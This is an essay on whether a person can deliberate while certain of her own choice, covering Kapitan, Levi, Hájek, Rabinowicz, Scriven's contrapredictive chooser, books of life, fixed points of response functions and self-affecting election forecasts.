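Several actions form a range of open alternatives for a chooser if she presumes that each is open to her and that she cannot do all of them. She may be able to do some of them together. For example, if she is choosing between going to the butcher's, going to the baker's and staying at home, she may be able to go to both shops.

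Hieronymi says that a person who is deciding must regard the future as depending on her decision, which is close to requiring efficacy. She does not require contingency. The table applies both conditions to the cases so far.

| Case | Certain in advance? | Depends on a decision? | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying some day | Yes | No | Neither |
| The genetic illness | No | No | Contingency |
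| Ana before her sister's forecast | No | Yes | Both |
| The adoption, if fully certain | Yes | Yes | Efficacy |
| The walk, if fully certain | Yes | Yes | Efficacy |

The person considering adoption therefore violates the contingency condition. She believes that she will adopt and is aware of believing it, so she cannot presume that her beliefs leave the matter open. The same is true of the walker just before 7:30. On Kapitan's account, neither sees an open alternative, so neither can be deliberating. Kapitan need not say that they have already decided, since he allows that people might predict what they will do without having decided to do it.

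Kapitan defends the contingency condition by arguing that efficacy is not enough. Nadia, choosing an ice cream, believes she would eat chocolate if she chose it. But chocolate gives her a rash and she dislikes the taste, so she believes she is bound not to choose it, and she does not consider it. Likewise, a compulsive truth-teller doesn't consider lying to his best friend, because he knows his desire to tell the truth is irresistible.

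Neither example tests the effect of certainty alone. Nadia has already found conclusive reasons against chocolate, and the truth-teller knows of a compulsion that would override any reason he found for lying. A proper test needs someone who is certain what she will do but has not finished weighing the reasons and knows of no compulsion. The person considering adoption meets these conditions, and she does seem to be deliberating. Kapitan's condition may still be true of most deliberators, since people rarely have such good evidence about their own choices.

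### Impossible, irrational or pointless

If deliberating while already certain of one's decision is impossible, nobody does it. If it is irrational, people may do it, but only by holding incoherent attitudes. If it is pointless, a person could do it coherently but would gain nothing.

According to Pendergraft, a rational person cannot weigh an option that she isn't aware of, such as a lift round the corner when she is looking for the stairs. She also cannot deliberate about doing something she knows to be impossible, or when she knows that deliberating will not affect her decision. Someone who is sure how she will decide need not be in any of these situations. The adoption case is thus evidence that a person can deliberate while certain of her decision, unless we define deliberation as requiring uncertainty about the result.

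The charge of irrationality fits the unhappy cases best. If Procrastinate is certain that he won't write the review and still decides to write it, he intends to do something he has ruled out. The walker has the same problem at 7:20 if she really has decided to stay in. Ana does not, because the intention she forms agrees with what she was certain of.

In *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, Pećnjak and Anić (2026) argue that deliberation would be pointless in an example of Neil Levy's. Sally is in a room with two doors, one of them locked. She knows that an infallible predictor has predicted which door she will choose and that this door is the unlocked one, but she does not know which door it is. Levy thinks that she can deliberate, because which door she goes through depends on her deliberation. Pećnjak and Anić reply that she might as well grab either handle, since whichever door she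 goes for will be unlocked.

Pećnjak and Anić are right that Sally can get out without thinking, but that is because nothing she cares about depends on which door she picks. If one door led to the sea and the other to a car park, she would have something to think about, and knowing that someone had foreseen her answer would not help her. Sally also isn't certain which door she will choose, so she meets both of Kapitan's conditions. Pećnjak and Anić also argue that nobody deliberates in a deterministic world, because nobody there controls her own thoughts. If that argument works, it applies equally to people who have no idea what they will do, so it does not depend on certainty.

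Someone who is already certain what she will choose may still have a reason to deliberate, depending on what she wants from it. If Ana is certain which soup she will order, she may as well order it. If her sister's assurance has made her certain that she will take a job in another city, she could also save time by accepting at once, but she would then be moving without having seen for herself that the job was worth it.

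### A being that knows all its own acts

An omniscient being is the limiting case, since it is always aware and certain of everything it will do. Kapitan concludes that such a being cannot deliberate or choose, and perhaps cannot intend anything. *Omniprescient Agency* observes that the principle behind this conclusion makes little difference to human beings, because their knowledge of the future is intermittent at best.

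Hunt's doubt about inferring "I have no alternative" from "I will do it" applies to this being too. Treating a future act as settled can be useful when planning, as when Ana decides to accept and then looks for a flat, but her certainty then comes from her decision and does not prevent it. Believing that there were no alternatives would also be useful if there really were none. So Hunt looks for an argument that would make the inference rational, and the plausible candidates he finds are arguments for fatalism.

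According to one of them, it was already true before Ana was born that she would accept, and nobody can now change the past. Hunt answers that whether this was true then depends on what she does on Friday. A theological version is harder to dismiss. If a God who cannot be mistaken believed before Ana was born that she would accept, that belief is itself a past event, and it guarantees that she will. Hunt does not endorse this argument, but he thinks a rational person might. An omniscient being would know whether the argument was sound. If it was not, the being could foresee all its own acts without concluding that it had no alternatives, and so could still decide. Hunt suspects that most people who find foreknowledge threatening are reasoning less carefully, like a soldier who sees no point in keeping his head down because he is either going to be shot or he isn't.

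Baker replies that a perfectly rational omniscient being would have to reason like a fatalist. Let *p* say that the being performs a certain intentional act, and let □ mean "in every future that the being can still bring about". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If *p* is true, the being believes *p*, and it believes that *p* depends on its deciding to perform the act.
2. It cannot give up these beliefs, because they are certainties that it did not reach by deliberating.
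3. □(while it holds these beliefs, it does not decide on an alternative), because a perfectly rational being cannot decide against what it is certain it will do.
4. So if *p* is true, □(it does not decide on an alternative).
5. If it cannot decide on an alternative, it cannot bring one about, since an alternative could then happen only by luck.
6. So if *p* is true, □*p*.

Hunt saw no good reason to infer the last line. Baker uses the argument against theories, such as Michael Smith's, according to which a person has most reason to do what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of herself would do or advise. If that ideal version cannot deliberate, it cannot explain anyone's reasons.

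The argument does not apply to Ana, who can revise her belief if the reasons surprise her. Even for an omniscient being, it may prove less than it seems to. A perfectly rational being that has just seen that one option is clearly best cannot choose another either, yet nobody would say that its choice was therefore out of its control. Baker could answer that in this example the being's own reasoning rules out the alternatives, whereas foreknowledge rules them out before the being starts to reason. That difference is real, but it makes the being's reasoning seem pointless more than irrational.

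The being might set its foreknowledge aside while it deliberates, as teachers ignore their students' musical tastes when marking papers. Baker objects that ignoring a fact makes sense only if the fact is irrelevant or likely to mislead. Theories like Smith's cannot identify those facts in advance, because these theories explain what counts as a good reason by what the ideal agent would choose.

Pendergraft argues that an omniscient being has no need to deliberate. A person deliberates about having another cup of coffee because she is unsure which choice is better, all things considered. A being that already knows how best to achieve its ends has nothing to weigh, even if it does not know what it will do. The case of an omniscient being therefore cannot show that knowing one's future acts makes deliberation pointless. Ana's sister has told her only what Ana will do, and Ana still has to find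 out whether the job is worth taking.

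## Certainty that removes options

Someone who is certain she will adopt a child can still weigh the reasons for adopting, but it is less clear that she is still choosing between adopting and not adopting. Isaac Levi holds that she isn't, because an act she is certain she won't perform is no longer one of her options. His view applies whether her certainty comes from a friend, a brain scan or her own reasoning.

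Levi calls a proposition a *serious possibility* for a person if it is consistent with everything she is certain of. For example, if Ana has not ruled out that the firm will go bankrupt next year, this is a serious possibility for her, however unlikely she thinks it. Levi applies the same standard to a person's own acts. In an example of his that Baker quotes, Sam is certain that he will not hand over his wallet, so paying is not a serious possibility for him. Rabinowicz points out that, on this view, Sam would not have the option of paying even if he knew that he was able to pay and thought it better to do so.

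According to Levi's *weak thesis*, a person choosing from a set of acts should judge, for each act, that her performing it is a serious possibility. In symbols, if K is everything she is certain of and hᵢ is the hypothesis that she performs the i-th act, K must be consistent with each hᵢ taken singly.

Suppose Ana can accept, decline or ask the firm for another week. The thesis allows her to be certain that she will do exactly one of these things, but not to be certain of anything more about which one. It rules out certainty that she will accept, and even certainty that she will not ask for another week. If she is certain that she will not ask, she can still choose, but only between accepting and declining.

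The thesis is about what a chooser should believe. Levi does not think that Ana contradicts herself if she believes her sister and regards herself as having only one option. She is no longer choosing, and to choose again she would have to stop being certain. Rabinowicz asks why a person should give up a probability estimate because the time to choose has come, and the same question arises about certainty. Ana's sister has as good a record on Friday as she had on Monday. Levi can reply that reasons for changing one's beliefs are practical, and that Ana needs to give up this belief to choose. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, doubts that such a change would meet Levi's own standard, which requires a change of belief to be the best available given the aims of the inquiry.

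Frederic Schick also defends a version of the weak thesis. In *Self-knowledge, uncertainty, and choice* (1988, first published in 1979), he asks when people can choose at all, or see any point in choosing. He starts from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who imagined history as a finished book whose pages fate only turns, and concluded that nobody in such a world could choose. The weak thesis does not imply this, because even if the book exists, Ana can choose as long as she hasn't read the page about Friday.

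### Deducing one's own choice

Ana might become certain of her choice without her sister's help, by reasoning from what she knows about herself:

1. She is certain that accepting would be better than declining, and that she will do one or the other.
2. She is certain that she will do whatever would be best.
3. She is certain of everything that follows from what she is certain of.
4. So she is certain that she will accept.
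5. An act is an option for her only if her performing it is consistent with everything she is certain of.
6. So accepting is her only option.

Accepting is now the best of Ana's options only in the sense in which the sole runner in a race is the fastest.

The same is true when there are more acts or when some are tied. Let O be the set of Ana's options, and let B be the set of options in O that her rule for choosing permits. If she is certain that she will choose something in B, then nothing outside B is a serious possibility for her, so nothing outside B is an option. O and B are therefore the same set. For example, if accepting and asking for another week are equally good, and both are better than declining, her certainty removes only declining from her options.

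Levi finds no contradiction in this, but he objects that a rule for choosing should sometimes exclude something a person could have chosen, and this rule never can. He derives the second premise from a claim about the bets a person should accept on her own choice. Rabinowicz disputes that claim, but someone might be certain of her own rationality without thinking about bets.

The trouble seems to come from a circle. What is best depends on what the options are, the options depend on what Ana will choose, and what she will choose depends on what is best. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, studies a more severe circle, in which choosing any available option guarantees that the choice fails the standard that guided it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, report that Gaifman would exclude a chooser's probabilities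 for her own acts from standard decision theory because they involve circularity. A milder remedy is to list the options before comparing them. Declining was a serious possibility on Tuesday, so Ana compares it with accepting. If the comparison then makes her certain that she won't decline, the rule has already excluded an option.

### Doubting one's own rationality

The second premise is the easiest to give up. Hájek argues that a rational person need not be certain that she is rational, and perhaps should not be. Her rationality is a contingent matter, and her evidence for it rarely removes all doubt. Even if she is certain that she is rational now, she may become less rational before she chooses, or never choose at all. If Ana thinks there is any chance that she will turn down the better job in a fit of nerves, declining is still a serious possibility for her.

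Giving up this premise causes some difficulty in game theory, which often assumes that the players' rationality is common knowledge: everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each player therefore knows that she is rational. Rabinowicz observes that if she can also work out which moves are rational, she knows that she won't make any of the others, contrary to the weak thesis.

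Rabinowicz, building on a proposal by Schick, suggests assuming only that each player believes everyone *else* is rational, believes that everyone believes this about everyone else, and so on. If Ana is bargaining over her salary, she has to think about what the firm's managers will do and what they expect from her, but she needn't assume that they are right to think her rational. The assumption has to be about belief rather than knowledge, because if Ana *knows* that the managers know she is rational, she can infer that she is.

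A person who faces a series of choices may also need to rely on her own later rationality. In a game Rabinowicz describes, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 9, or pass the move to the second player. The second player can stop, which gives both 0, or pass the move back. The first player then chooses between 10 each and 0 each. Passing at the start makes sense only if the first player expects to choose 10 each at the end.

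Levi allows this prediction, because his thesis covers only the choice a person is making now. Schick extends the weak thesis to choices a person expects to face later, on the grounds that she can already agonise over them. Rabinowicz objects that someone who cannot predict her later choices cannot justify passing. This objection seems too strong, since Schick's extension rules out only certainty. Suppose the numbers measure how much the first player values each result, and she is 95% sure that passing will end in the 10s. Passing is then worth 9.5 to her on average, which is better than 9.

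### Not yet knowing what is best

Someone who is certain of her own rationality may still not know what she will do. On Tuesday Ana might be certain that she will take the better course without having worked out which one it is. Hájek makes this reply to Levi, and adds that the inferior options remain serious possibilities until the chooser rules them out. He in effect denies the third premise. The facts Ana is certain of may imply that accepting is best, just as the rules of arithmetic imply the answer to a sum that nobody has done.

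Levi could answer that what matters is what Ana's beliefs commit her to, whether or not she has drawn the conclusion. He describes a person in this position as committed to full belief that she will choose the better act. But if commitments determine what is seriously possible, Ana may lose an option without noticing. She would go on carefully comparing two acts, although by Levi's standard she had only one option. This makes it much harder to see how losing an option would interfere with her deliberation.

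One might instead limit the argument to ideal reasoners, who see at once everything that follows from their beliefs. Hájek replies that such a reasoner has no need to deliberate because of her rationality, not because she predicts her choice. He cites Robert Stalnaker's remark that someone who already knows all the consequences of what she knows does not need to deliberate, in the sense of working out what she should do.

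Ana does have to work out which option is better, and her deduction comes too late to interfere with the comparison. She can't use the first premise until she has found that accepting is better, and by then she only has to decide. Baker's objection to deliberating while certain does not apply to certainty that rests on one's own conclusion about what to do. Ana's deduced certainty rests mainly on such a conclusion, though it also depends on her belief that she does what she concludes is best.

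Her sister's forecast can reach her earlier, when she has hardly begun to think about the job. If it makes her certain then that she will accept, the fifth premise alone implies that declining is no longer an option for her. Doubting her own rationality or being slow to draw conclusions doesn't help her, because the argument doesn't use the second or third premise here. Whether the forecast ends her choice depends entirely on whether Levi is right about what an option is.

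### What counts as an option

One alternative is to keep only Kapitan's efficacy condition, so that an act is an option for Ana if she would do it were she to choose it. Declining then remains an option even when she is certain she will accept, so she can still compare the two. Hájek gives the example of a diner who is certain he will choose the red wine but is still able to choose the white. The rule for choosing can still be useful to him after he has made up his mind, by confirming that the red is the better choice.

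Levi agrees, citing Schick's 1979 article, that a person must believe she would carry out whatever option she chose. In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), Joyce likewise argues that a person cannot see herself as entirely free to do something unless she believes that deciding to do it will cause her to do it. Liu and Price quote Joyce's formal version, which he calls Efficacy: P(A | dA) = 1 and P(not-A | d(not-A)) = 1, where dA is the decision to do A. Levi also requires that the act be a serious possibility. Rabinowicz calls this requirement controversial and grants it only for the sake of argument, so his discussion of Levi does not independently support it.

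Rabinowicz also mentions a less controversial test. An act is not an option for a person if she believes both that she won't do it and that she wouldn't do it even if she deliberated about it. Suppose a diner is certain that she won't have pudding, but only because she never looks at the pudding menu. If she looked, she might well order something. Levi's definition excludes pudding as an option for her, but Rabinowicz's test does not. The table compares the definitions on this case, on Ana's, and on one adapted from Hájek, in which a restaurant offers customers a shot of petrol.

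| Act that the person is certain she won't do | Levi's definition | Rabinowicz's test | Efficacy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering pudding, which she might do if she read the menu | Not an option | May be an option | An option |
| Drinking the petrol, which she would never do | Not an option | Not an option | An option |
| Declining the job, when her sister has convinced her that she will weigh the offer and accept | Not an option | Not an option | An option |

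In the most important case here, Rabinowicz's test gives the same result as Levi's view. The sister has predicted that Ana will accept *after* thinking it over, so Ana believes that she won't decline even if she considers declining. But Rabinowicz justifies his test by saying that deliberating about such an act would seem pointless. That is true of the petrol, but Ana has to consider declining if she is to see for herself why the job is worth taking.

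If efficacy alone makes an act an option, then drinking petrol is an option, which is odd. This does little harm, since drinking petrol will always rank last. A more technical difficulty arises when Ana judges what would probably happen if she declined. The usual formula for the probability of a result B given an act A is P(B and A) / P(A), which becomes zero divided by zero if she gives declining a probability of zero. Rabinowicz suggests allowing conditional probabilities even for acts to which a person gives no chance, and people do seem to have them. Ana can be certain that she is leaving and still know that she would probably see her friends every week if she stayed.

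It is also hard to say which acts efficacy covers. Schwarz (2020) argues in *Objects of Choice* that a description of a person's options should include nothing she is unsure of, but be detailed enough to distinguish all the acts available to her. These demands often conflict. Ana can't be sure that a letter will arrive, so "getting a letter of acceptance to the firm" fails the first demand. "Trying to accept" is safer, but it doesn't distinguish writing from phoning. Schwarz finds all the existing proposals unsatisfactory and suggests adding a special set of "virtual" options to the model of a rational agent. His problem concerns what a person's acts will lead to, and it would arise for Ana even if she had no idea what she was going to choose.

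### Certainty as the end of deliberation

Joyce rejects Levi's ban on probabilities but seems to nearly agree with him about certainty. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he describes a person whose confidence that she will decide on an act rises and falls as the act looks better or worse to her. Her deliberation ordinarily ends when she becomes certain that she will decide one way or the other.

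But Joyce also thinks that becoming certain in this way *is* deciding. Ana's belief that she is deciding to accept makes itself true, so she needs no prior evidence for it. He also holds that someone deliberating may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, so Ana can disregard her sister's record, however good it is. His concession about certainty therefore gives Levi little help with the disputed case, in which Ana believes her sister but has not yet decided. Liu and Price consider Joyce's dispute with Levi largely verbal, because Joyce treats what others would call an intention as a kind of belief.

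In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes (2016) objects to the claim that a chooser may believe what she likes about her own decision. In an example from David Velleman, a nurse will take a patient wherever the doctor says. Velleman thinks the doctor is entitled to predict any of several destinations, even if he already knows where the patient will go, because whatever he predicts will come true. Fernandes replies that such a belief is justified only after he has formed it, if at all. If Ana has conclusive evidence that she will accept, she is not justified in believing that she will decline merely because that belief would be true if she formed it.

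Fernandes thinks ignorance is a more promising explanation of why choices appear free. On this view, Ana's options seem open to her partly because each is a serious possibility. She can still assign them probabilities, which can help her plan. For example, she might view a flat because she thinks she will probably accept. This plausibly explains how the choice looks to Ana before her sister phones. It doesn't follow that she has nothing left to choose afterwards. Her ignorance may explain why declining seemed open, but it may not be what made declining an option.

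## Predictions that change what they predict

If Ana were contrary, she would turn the job down just because her sister told her she would take it. We need to know how Ana would react to each announced forecast to see which ones can come true.

A *revealed prediction* is one that reaches the chooser before she chooses. Ana's *response function*, f, gives what she would do after each revealed prediction she might receive. (This f describes one person, unlike the f that stood for the laws of nature in the definition of determinism.) If her sister announces P, Ana's action A is f(P). The prediction is correct if P = A, so a revealed prediction succeeds only if

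P = f(P).

A prediction that meets this condition is a *fixed point* of f. With two options, Ana might hear either of two predictions and respond to each in either of two ways, so there are four possible response functions.

| Response function | Told that she will accept | Told that she will decline | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | Accepts | Accepts | "Accept" |
| Always decline | Declines | Declines | "Decline" |
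| Comply | Accepts | Declines | Both |
| Defy | Declines | Accepts | None |

If Ana always does something other than what her sister predicts, her sister cannot announce a correct prediction, however well she knows Ana. If Ana always does what her sister predicts, any prediction her sister announces will be correct, so her sister cannot decide which one to announce just by knowing that Ana will comply.

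A person may respond differently to a prediction she believes than to one she only hears. A student who hears that she will pass an exam may keep studying if she doubts it, but stop and fail if she believes it. She stops because her belief removes her reason to study, not because she wants to defy the prediction. Someone who defies a prediction usually doesn't believe it, since otherwise she would be intending to do something she was sure she wouldn't do.

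### Scriven's contrary chooser

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, started from public forecasts that defeat themselves, such as the pollster George Gallup's forecast that Thomas Dewey would win the US presidency. Scriven noticed that a forecast can have this effect even if nobody announces it. For example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, takes more care, and doesn't have one.

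Scriven called a person *contrapredictive* if surprising the predictor is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options. Suppose Ana's sister tells her a prediction about whether she will accept a job. Accepting is worth 10 to Ana and declining is worth 7. If surprising her sister is worth another 4, a prediction that she will accept makes declining worth 11, so she declines. A prediction that she will decline makes accepting worth 14, so she accepts. If surprising her sister is worth only 2, she accepts whatever the prediction. The same liking for surprise can therefore make a person contrapredictive about lunch but not about her career, where the options differ more in value.

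Scriven then argued that a contrapredictive person can be unpredictable even if the predictor keeps quiet:

1. The predictor reasons correctly from some body of information, I.
2. The chooser is contrapredictive. She also knows that the predictor has I, and she can work out what follows from it before she has to choose.
3. Suppose that I implies that she will accept, and that this is true.
4. Then she works out that the predictor expects her to accept, and she declines.
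5. This contradicts the supposition, and the same reasoning applies to every other option.
6. So I either implies nothing about which option she will choose or implies something false.

Giving the predictor more information doesn't help, because the chooser has it too. Scriven thought exact laws might allow someone to explain a choice afterwards even though nobody could have predicted it. He therefore rejected only the definition of determinism as predictability in principle, and did not conclude that choices have no causes.

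To show that he could defy predictions, Scriven proposed an experiment. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns it the other way. Scriven reasoned that each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted, so after ten rounds there is only one chance in 1,024 that he has never defied the psychologist's prediction. But an all-knowing psychologist would also know about the announcements and could silently predict that Scriven would turn the other way each time, so the experiment shows only that people can defy predictions they hear.

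### Who finishes calculating

Lewis and Richardson's *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) found a hidden premise in the argument about silent predictors. The predictor has to calculate what the chooser will do, including how she will calculate, and she has to duplicate his calculation to defy him. The more calculating one of them does, the more the other may need to do.

Suppose the predictor and the chooser each need an hour more than the other has. If the chooser has ten hours, a predictor with eleven can finish, and if the predictor has eleven, a chooser with twelve can finish. No pair of times allows both to finish, but Scriven's argument requires that both do. If the predictor runs out of time, his failure shows only that he was too slow for this chooser. If the chooser runs out of time, she can't work out which prediction to defy. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that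 both could have enough time the Compatibility Premise, and they see no reason to accept it.

Scriven could let the chooser calculate for as long as she likes. But then the predictor may do the same, and if they cannot both finish, neither ever stops, because once one stopped, the other would have only a finite calculation to deal with and could eventually finish. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

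They do accept that for every predictor there could be some chooser whom he cannot predict. Scriven wanted to show that there could be a chooser whom no possible predictor could predict. The weaker result still shows that no predictor could succeed against every possible chooser who had the same information and enough time.

None of this helps Ana's sister if she tells Ana her forecast. Ana then doesn't need to duplicate the forecast, and she can do the opposite of what she heard with almost no calculation.

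### Reading one's own future

In *Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life* (1968), Alvin Goldman imagines a person who reads correct predictions about himself. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012), Goldman finds an old library book that bears his name and records his whole life. He looks up an entry for 18 minutes later, which reads "He is reading this sentence," and plans to refute the book by not reading that sentence at the stated time. He closes the book and starts to reminisce, then reopens it at an account of his childhood and loses track of time. At 3:21 he remembers his plan. Thinking the entry was for 3:19, he concludes that he has already refuted the book and turns to the page to check. He reads the sentence and sees that the entry is for 3:21.

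Goldman used the story to suggest that a deterministic world could contain written predictions of people's actions and still look very much like ours. The character wants to defy the book, but his memory is too bad for him to respond as a defier would, so the entry is a fixed point, meaning that it comes true even though he has read it.

Broadview Press' *15.7 Free Will* (2011), a note accompanying a textbook, discusses Fred Schmidlap, who is so perverse that he acts against whatever he reads about himself. Nobody could write a correct book of life for Fred to read. A psychologist could still predict the colour of his socks if she kept the prediction secret from him, and a less perverse person could read a book about his own life without making it false.

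### One equation too many

I. J. Good returned to the question of calculating power in *Free Will and Speed of Computation* (1971). Rummens and Cuypers group him with writers who treat the problem as a race won by whoever calculates faster. The predictor works out how the chooser will react to his first prediction and secretly corrects it, and the chooser works out the correction and reacts to that.

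Rummens and Cuypers stop the race by giving the predictor a deadline. The predictor studies the situation at time t₀ and must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at t₁. A voter reads the slip and then votes 0 or 1 in a referendum at t₂. The gap between t₁ and t₂ gives the voter time to react, however fast the predictor is. If she always votes the opposite of what she reads, then A = not-P, where A is her vote and P is the prediction. A correct prediction would have to satisfy P = not-P, which has no solution.

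This can happen in a fully deterministic universe. Let U₀ be the state of the universe at t₀, and let g and h be the functions by which the laws lead from U₀ to the slip and to the vote. An external predictor, who is not part of the universe, makes a prediction P* that satisfies

P = g(U₀), A = h(U₀), P* = A.

There are three unknowns here and three equations. The external predictor calculates the vote and adopts the result as P*. For the embedded predictor, who writes the slip, the equations are

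P = g(U₀), A = h(U₀), P = A.

The only two unknowns now are the slip and the vote. The laws and the state at t₀ already fix both, and nothing guarantees that they match.

Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it finds no solution. The voter reads 0 and votes 1. Anyone who knows the arrangement can foresee this, including the predictor itself. But the predictor cannot fix its answer by writing 1, because the voter would then vote 0. Rummens and Cuypers use this example to argue, against Scriven, that full information about the universe does imply how the voter will vote, even though an embedded predictor that has to reveal its answer cannot deduce the vote without changing it.

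The voter can't defy the external predictor. By definition, P* is whatever she does, so defying it would mean doing the opposite of what she does. She could defy an onlooker who silently corrects the slip, if she discovered the onlooker's note and defied that instead. But as Scriven points out, the number of predictors a person can prove wrong is at most one fewer than the number of her options. If one onlooker has written 0 and another has written 1, the voter must prove one of them right.

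Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues that there is nothing paradoxical here. He imagines a row of falling dominoes with two slots near the end for a heavy block. In one slot the block props up the last domino, and in the other it lets the domino fall. The predictor must put the block in the propping slot to predict that the domino will fall, and in the other slot to predict that it will stand. If we ignore what the positions mean, the predictor has to prop up the domino and have it fall, or leave it without support and have it stand, which is unsurprisingly impossible. Syrakos hopes that people have a free will that physics does not determine, but he concludes that the paradox doesn't support this.

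Rummens and Cuypers also deny that being unpredictable makes a person free. A simple machine can defy predictions, and a man who hears that he will help his neighbour mend a shed is no less free if he sees no reason not to and helps. They suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions, because they reject some and go along with others depending on the circumstances. Ana might accept the job after hearing her sister's forecast, but decline it if she learned that the firm had paid her sister to make the forecast. Rummens and Cuypers think this kind of control might be part of free will, but they leave the argument for another occasion.

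### How late a chooser can defy

The gap between the prediction and the action has to be long enough for the chooser to react. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues measured a similar gap in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016). Participants could press a button with one foot whenever they liked. They scored a point if a light was green when they pressed, and lost if it had already turned red. Their opponent was a brain-computer interface that monitored electrical activity on the scalp for the readiness potential, a signal that builds up in roughly the last second before a spontaneous movement.

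In the first stage of the game, the light turned red at random times, and the researchers used the recordings to train the interface. In the next stage, the interface turned the light red when it detected that a participant was about to move. The researchers then told the participants what the interface was doing and asked them to try to move unpredictably. Participants could cancel a movement if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began. If it turned red later than that, they started to move anyway, though they could sometimes stop before pressing the button.

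The red light in effect gave participants a prediction that they were about to move. They could prove it wrong if it came early enough, but in the last fifth of a second before the movement, their response function changed from "defy" to "always move". The comparison with Ana is loose, however. Participants stopped because the game rewarded stopping, not to refute a prediction. They also had no reason to press the button at one moment rather than another, so the experiment does not show how a prediction affects someone who is weighing reasons.

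### Are correct announcements exceptional?

Rummens and Cuypers call the person who always complies an exceptional case, and they hold that equations of the form P = f(P) generally have no solution. We can check this by counting response functions. With n options, a chooser can respond to each of n predictions in n ways, so there are nⁿ response functions. A function has no fixed point if the chooser's response to every prediction differs from the prediction. That leaves n − 1 possible responses to each, so (n − 1)ⁿ functions have no fixed point. Their share of the total is

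((n − 1)/n)ⁿ.

The share of response functions with no fixed point is 1/4 for two options, 8/27 (about 30%) for three, and about 35% for ten. It approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of options grows. So with two or more options, most response functions have at least one fixed point.

For a prediction to come true, the response function must have a fixed point and the predictor must announce it. If we pick a response function and a prediction at random, the prediction comes true with probability 1/n. Rummens and Cuypers are therefore right that determinism doesn't ensure that an embedded predictor will write down a correct prediction. But a predictor who understands the chooser can look for a fixed point and, if there is one, announce it.

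We also have no reason to think all response functions are equally common. Many people would do the same thing whatever prediction they heard, at least when the choice matters to them. The man with the shed is probably one of them. Such people have constant response functions, which always have a fixed point. Rummens and Cuypers do not consider these people when they contrast the defier with the person who complies.

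A book of life is a harder case, because it contains many predictions for the same reader. Rummens and Cuypers call a readable one "a quirky exception". Suppose a book covers ten choices with two options each, and the reader's response to each entry depends only on that entry. If we choose her ten response functions at random, the chance that all of them have a fixed point is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. But her response to one entry may depend on everything she has read. We should then treat the whole book as a single prediction, one of 1,024 possible books about those ten choices. If we choose her response to whole books at random, the chance that at least one of them would come true is about 63%. Whether readable books of life are rare therefore depends on how their readers react, and we can't settle it by counting alone.

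### Forecasting shares and probabilities

A forecast can also be a number, such as the share of voters who will support a candidate. In 1954, Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that such a forecast can be correct even if people react to it.

Let p be the share a pollster announces for a candidate, and f(p) the share the candidate then gets. The candidate's share must be between 0% and 100%, so f(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0% and at most zero when p is 100%. If f is continuous (has no jumps), then f(p) − p must be zero for some p from 0% to 100%. At that value of p, called a fixed point, the candidate gets the share the pollster announced. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Simon used the more general Brouwer fixed-point theorem.

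Suppose that 62% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast. For every percentage point above 50 that a pollster announces, half a percent of all voters switch from the candidate to the underdog. If the pollster announces 62%, the candidate gets only 56%. But if the pollster announces 58%, the candidate loses 4 points and gets 58%, as predicted.

Scriven objected that real voters may not react so smoothly. Suppose a candidate has 55% support, but 10% of voters will desert her if a forecast shows her winning. If the pollster announces 50% or less, she gets 55%, and if he announces more than 50%, she gets 45%. No announcement is correct, because f drops from above p to below p at 50% without ever equalling it. If only 3% of voters would desert her, the pollster could correctly announce 52%. Scriven also pointed out that the pollster succeeds partly because he knows how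 people will react and they do not. A voter rich enough to repeat the research could set out to spoil the forecast.

No election has a continuous response function, because votes come in whole numbers. Even if people react gradually, the best possible forecast might therefore be off by a few votes, which would be accurate enough for most purposes.

The same reasoning applies to one person if the predictor announces a probability. Suppose Ana's sister announces that Ana will accept with probability q, and let f(q) be the probability that Ana accepts after hearing this. If f is continuous, her sister can announce a correct probability. But if Ana is a strict defier, she accepts when q is below one half and otherwise declines. Then f(q) is 1 when q is below one half and 0 otherwise, so it never equals q.

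Ana loses this immunity if she randomises. If she tosses a fair coin whenever her sister announces exactly one half, then f(½) = ½ and her sister's forecast is correct. Scriven thought that a contrapredictive person could defy statistical predictions as easily as any others. If the predictor concludes that the person will choose from the first half of a list r% of the time, the person can do so (100 − r)% of the time. But this rule is continuous and has a fixed point at 50%. To defy a forecast of 50%, the person would have to treat it differently, for example by always choosing from the first half of the list after hearing it.

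The sister's success would be of little use, because a forecast of one half is correct about Ana's chances but doesn't help anyone tell whether she will take the job.

### Does determinism supply a predictor?

A *counterpredictive device* is a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes green if told that it will flash red, and red if told that it will flash green. Such a box would be easy to build. In a deterministic universe, the past fixes which light will flash, so it may seem that a machine with enough information about the past could correctly calculate which one, tell the box, and so be wrong.

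In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) replies that determinism doesn't guarantee that a "natural oracle" is possible. This is her term for a part of the universe that can predict every future event from knowledge of the past. The laws determine the future only from the *total* state of the universe. In Newton's physics, any list of past events, however long, is compatible with different futures, because the pull of a body not on the list could change what happens next. A predictor would have to know that its list was complete, and it could go on observing forever without finding that out.

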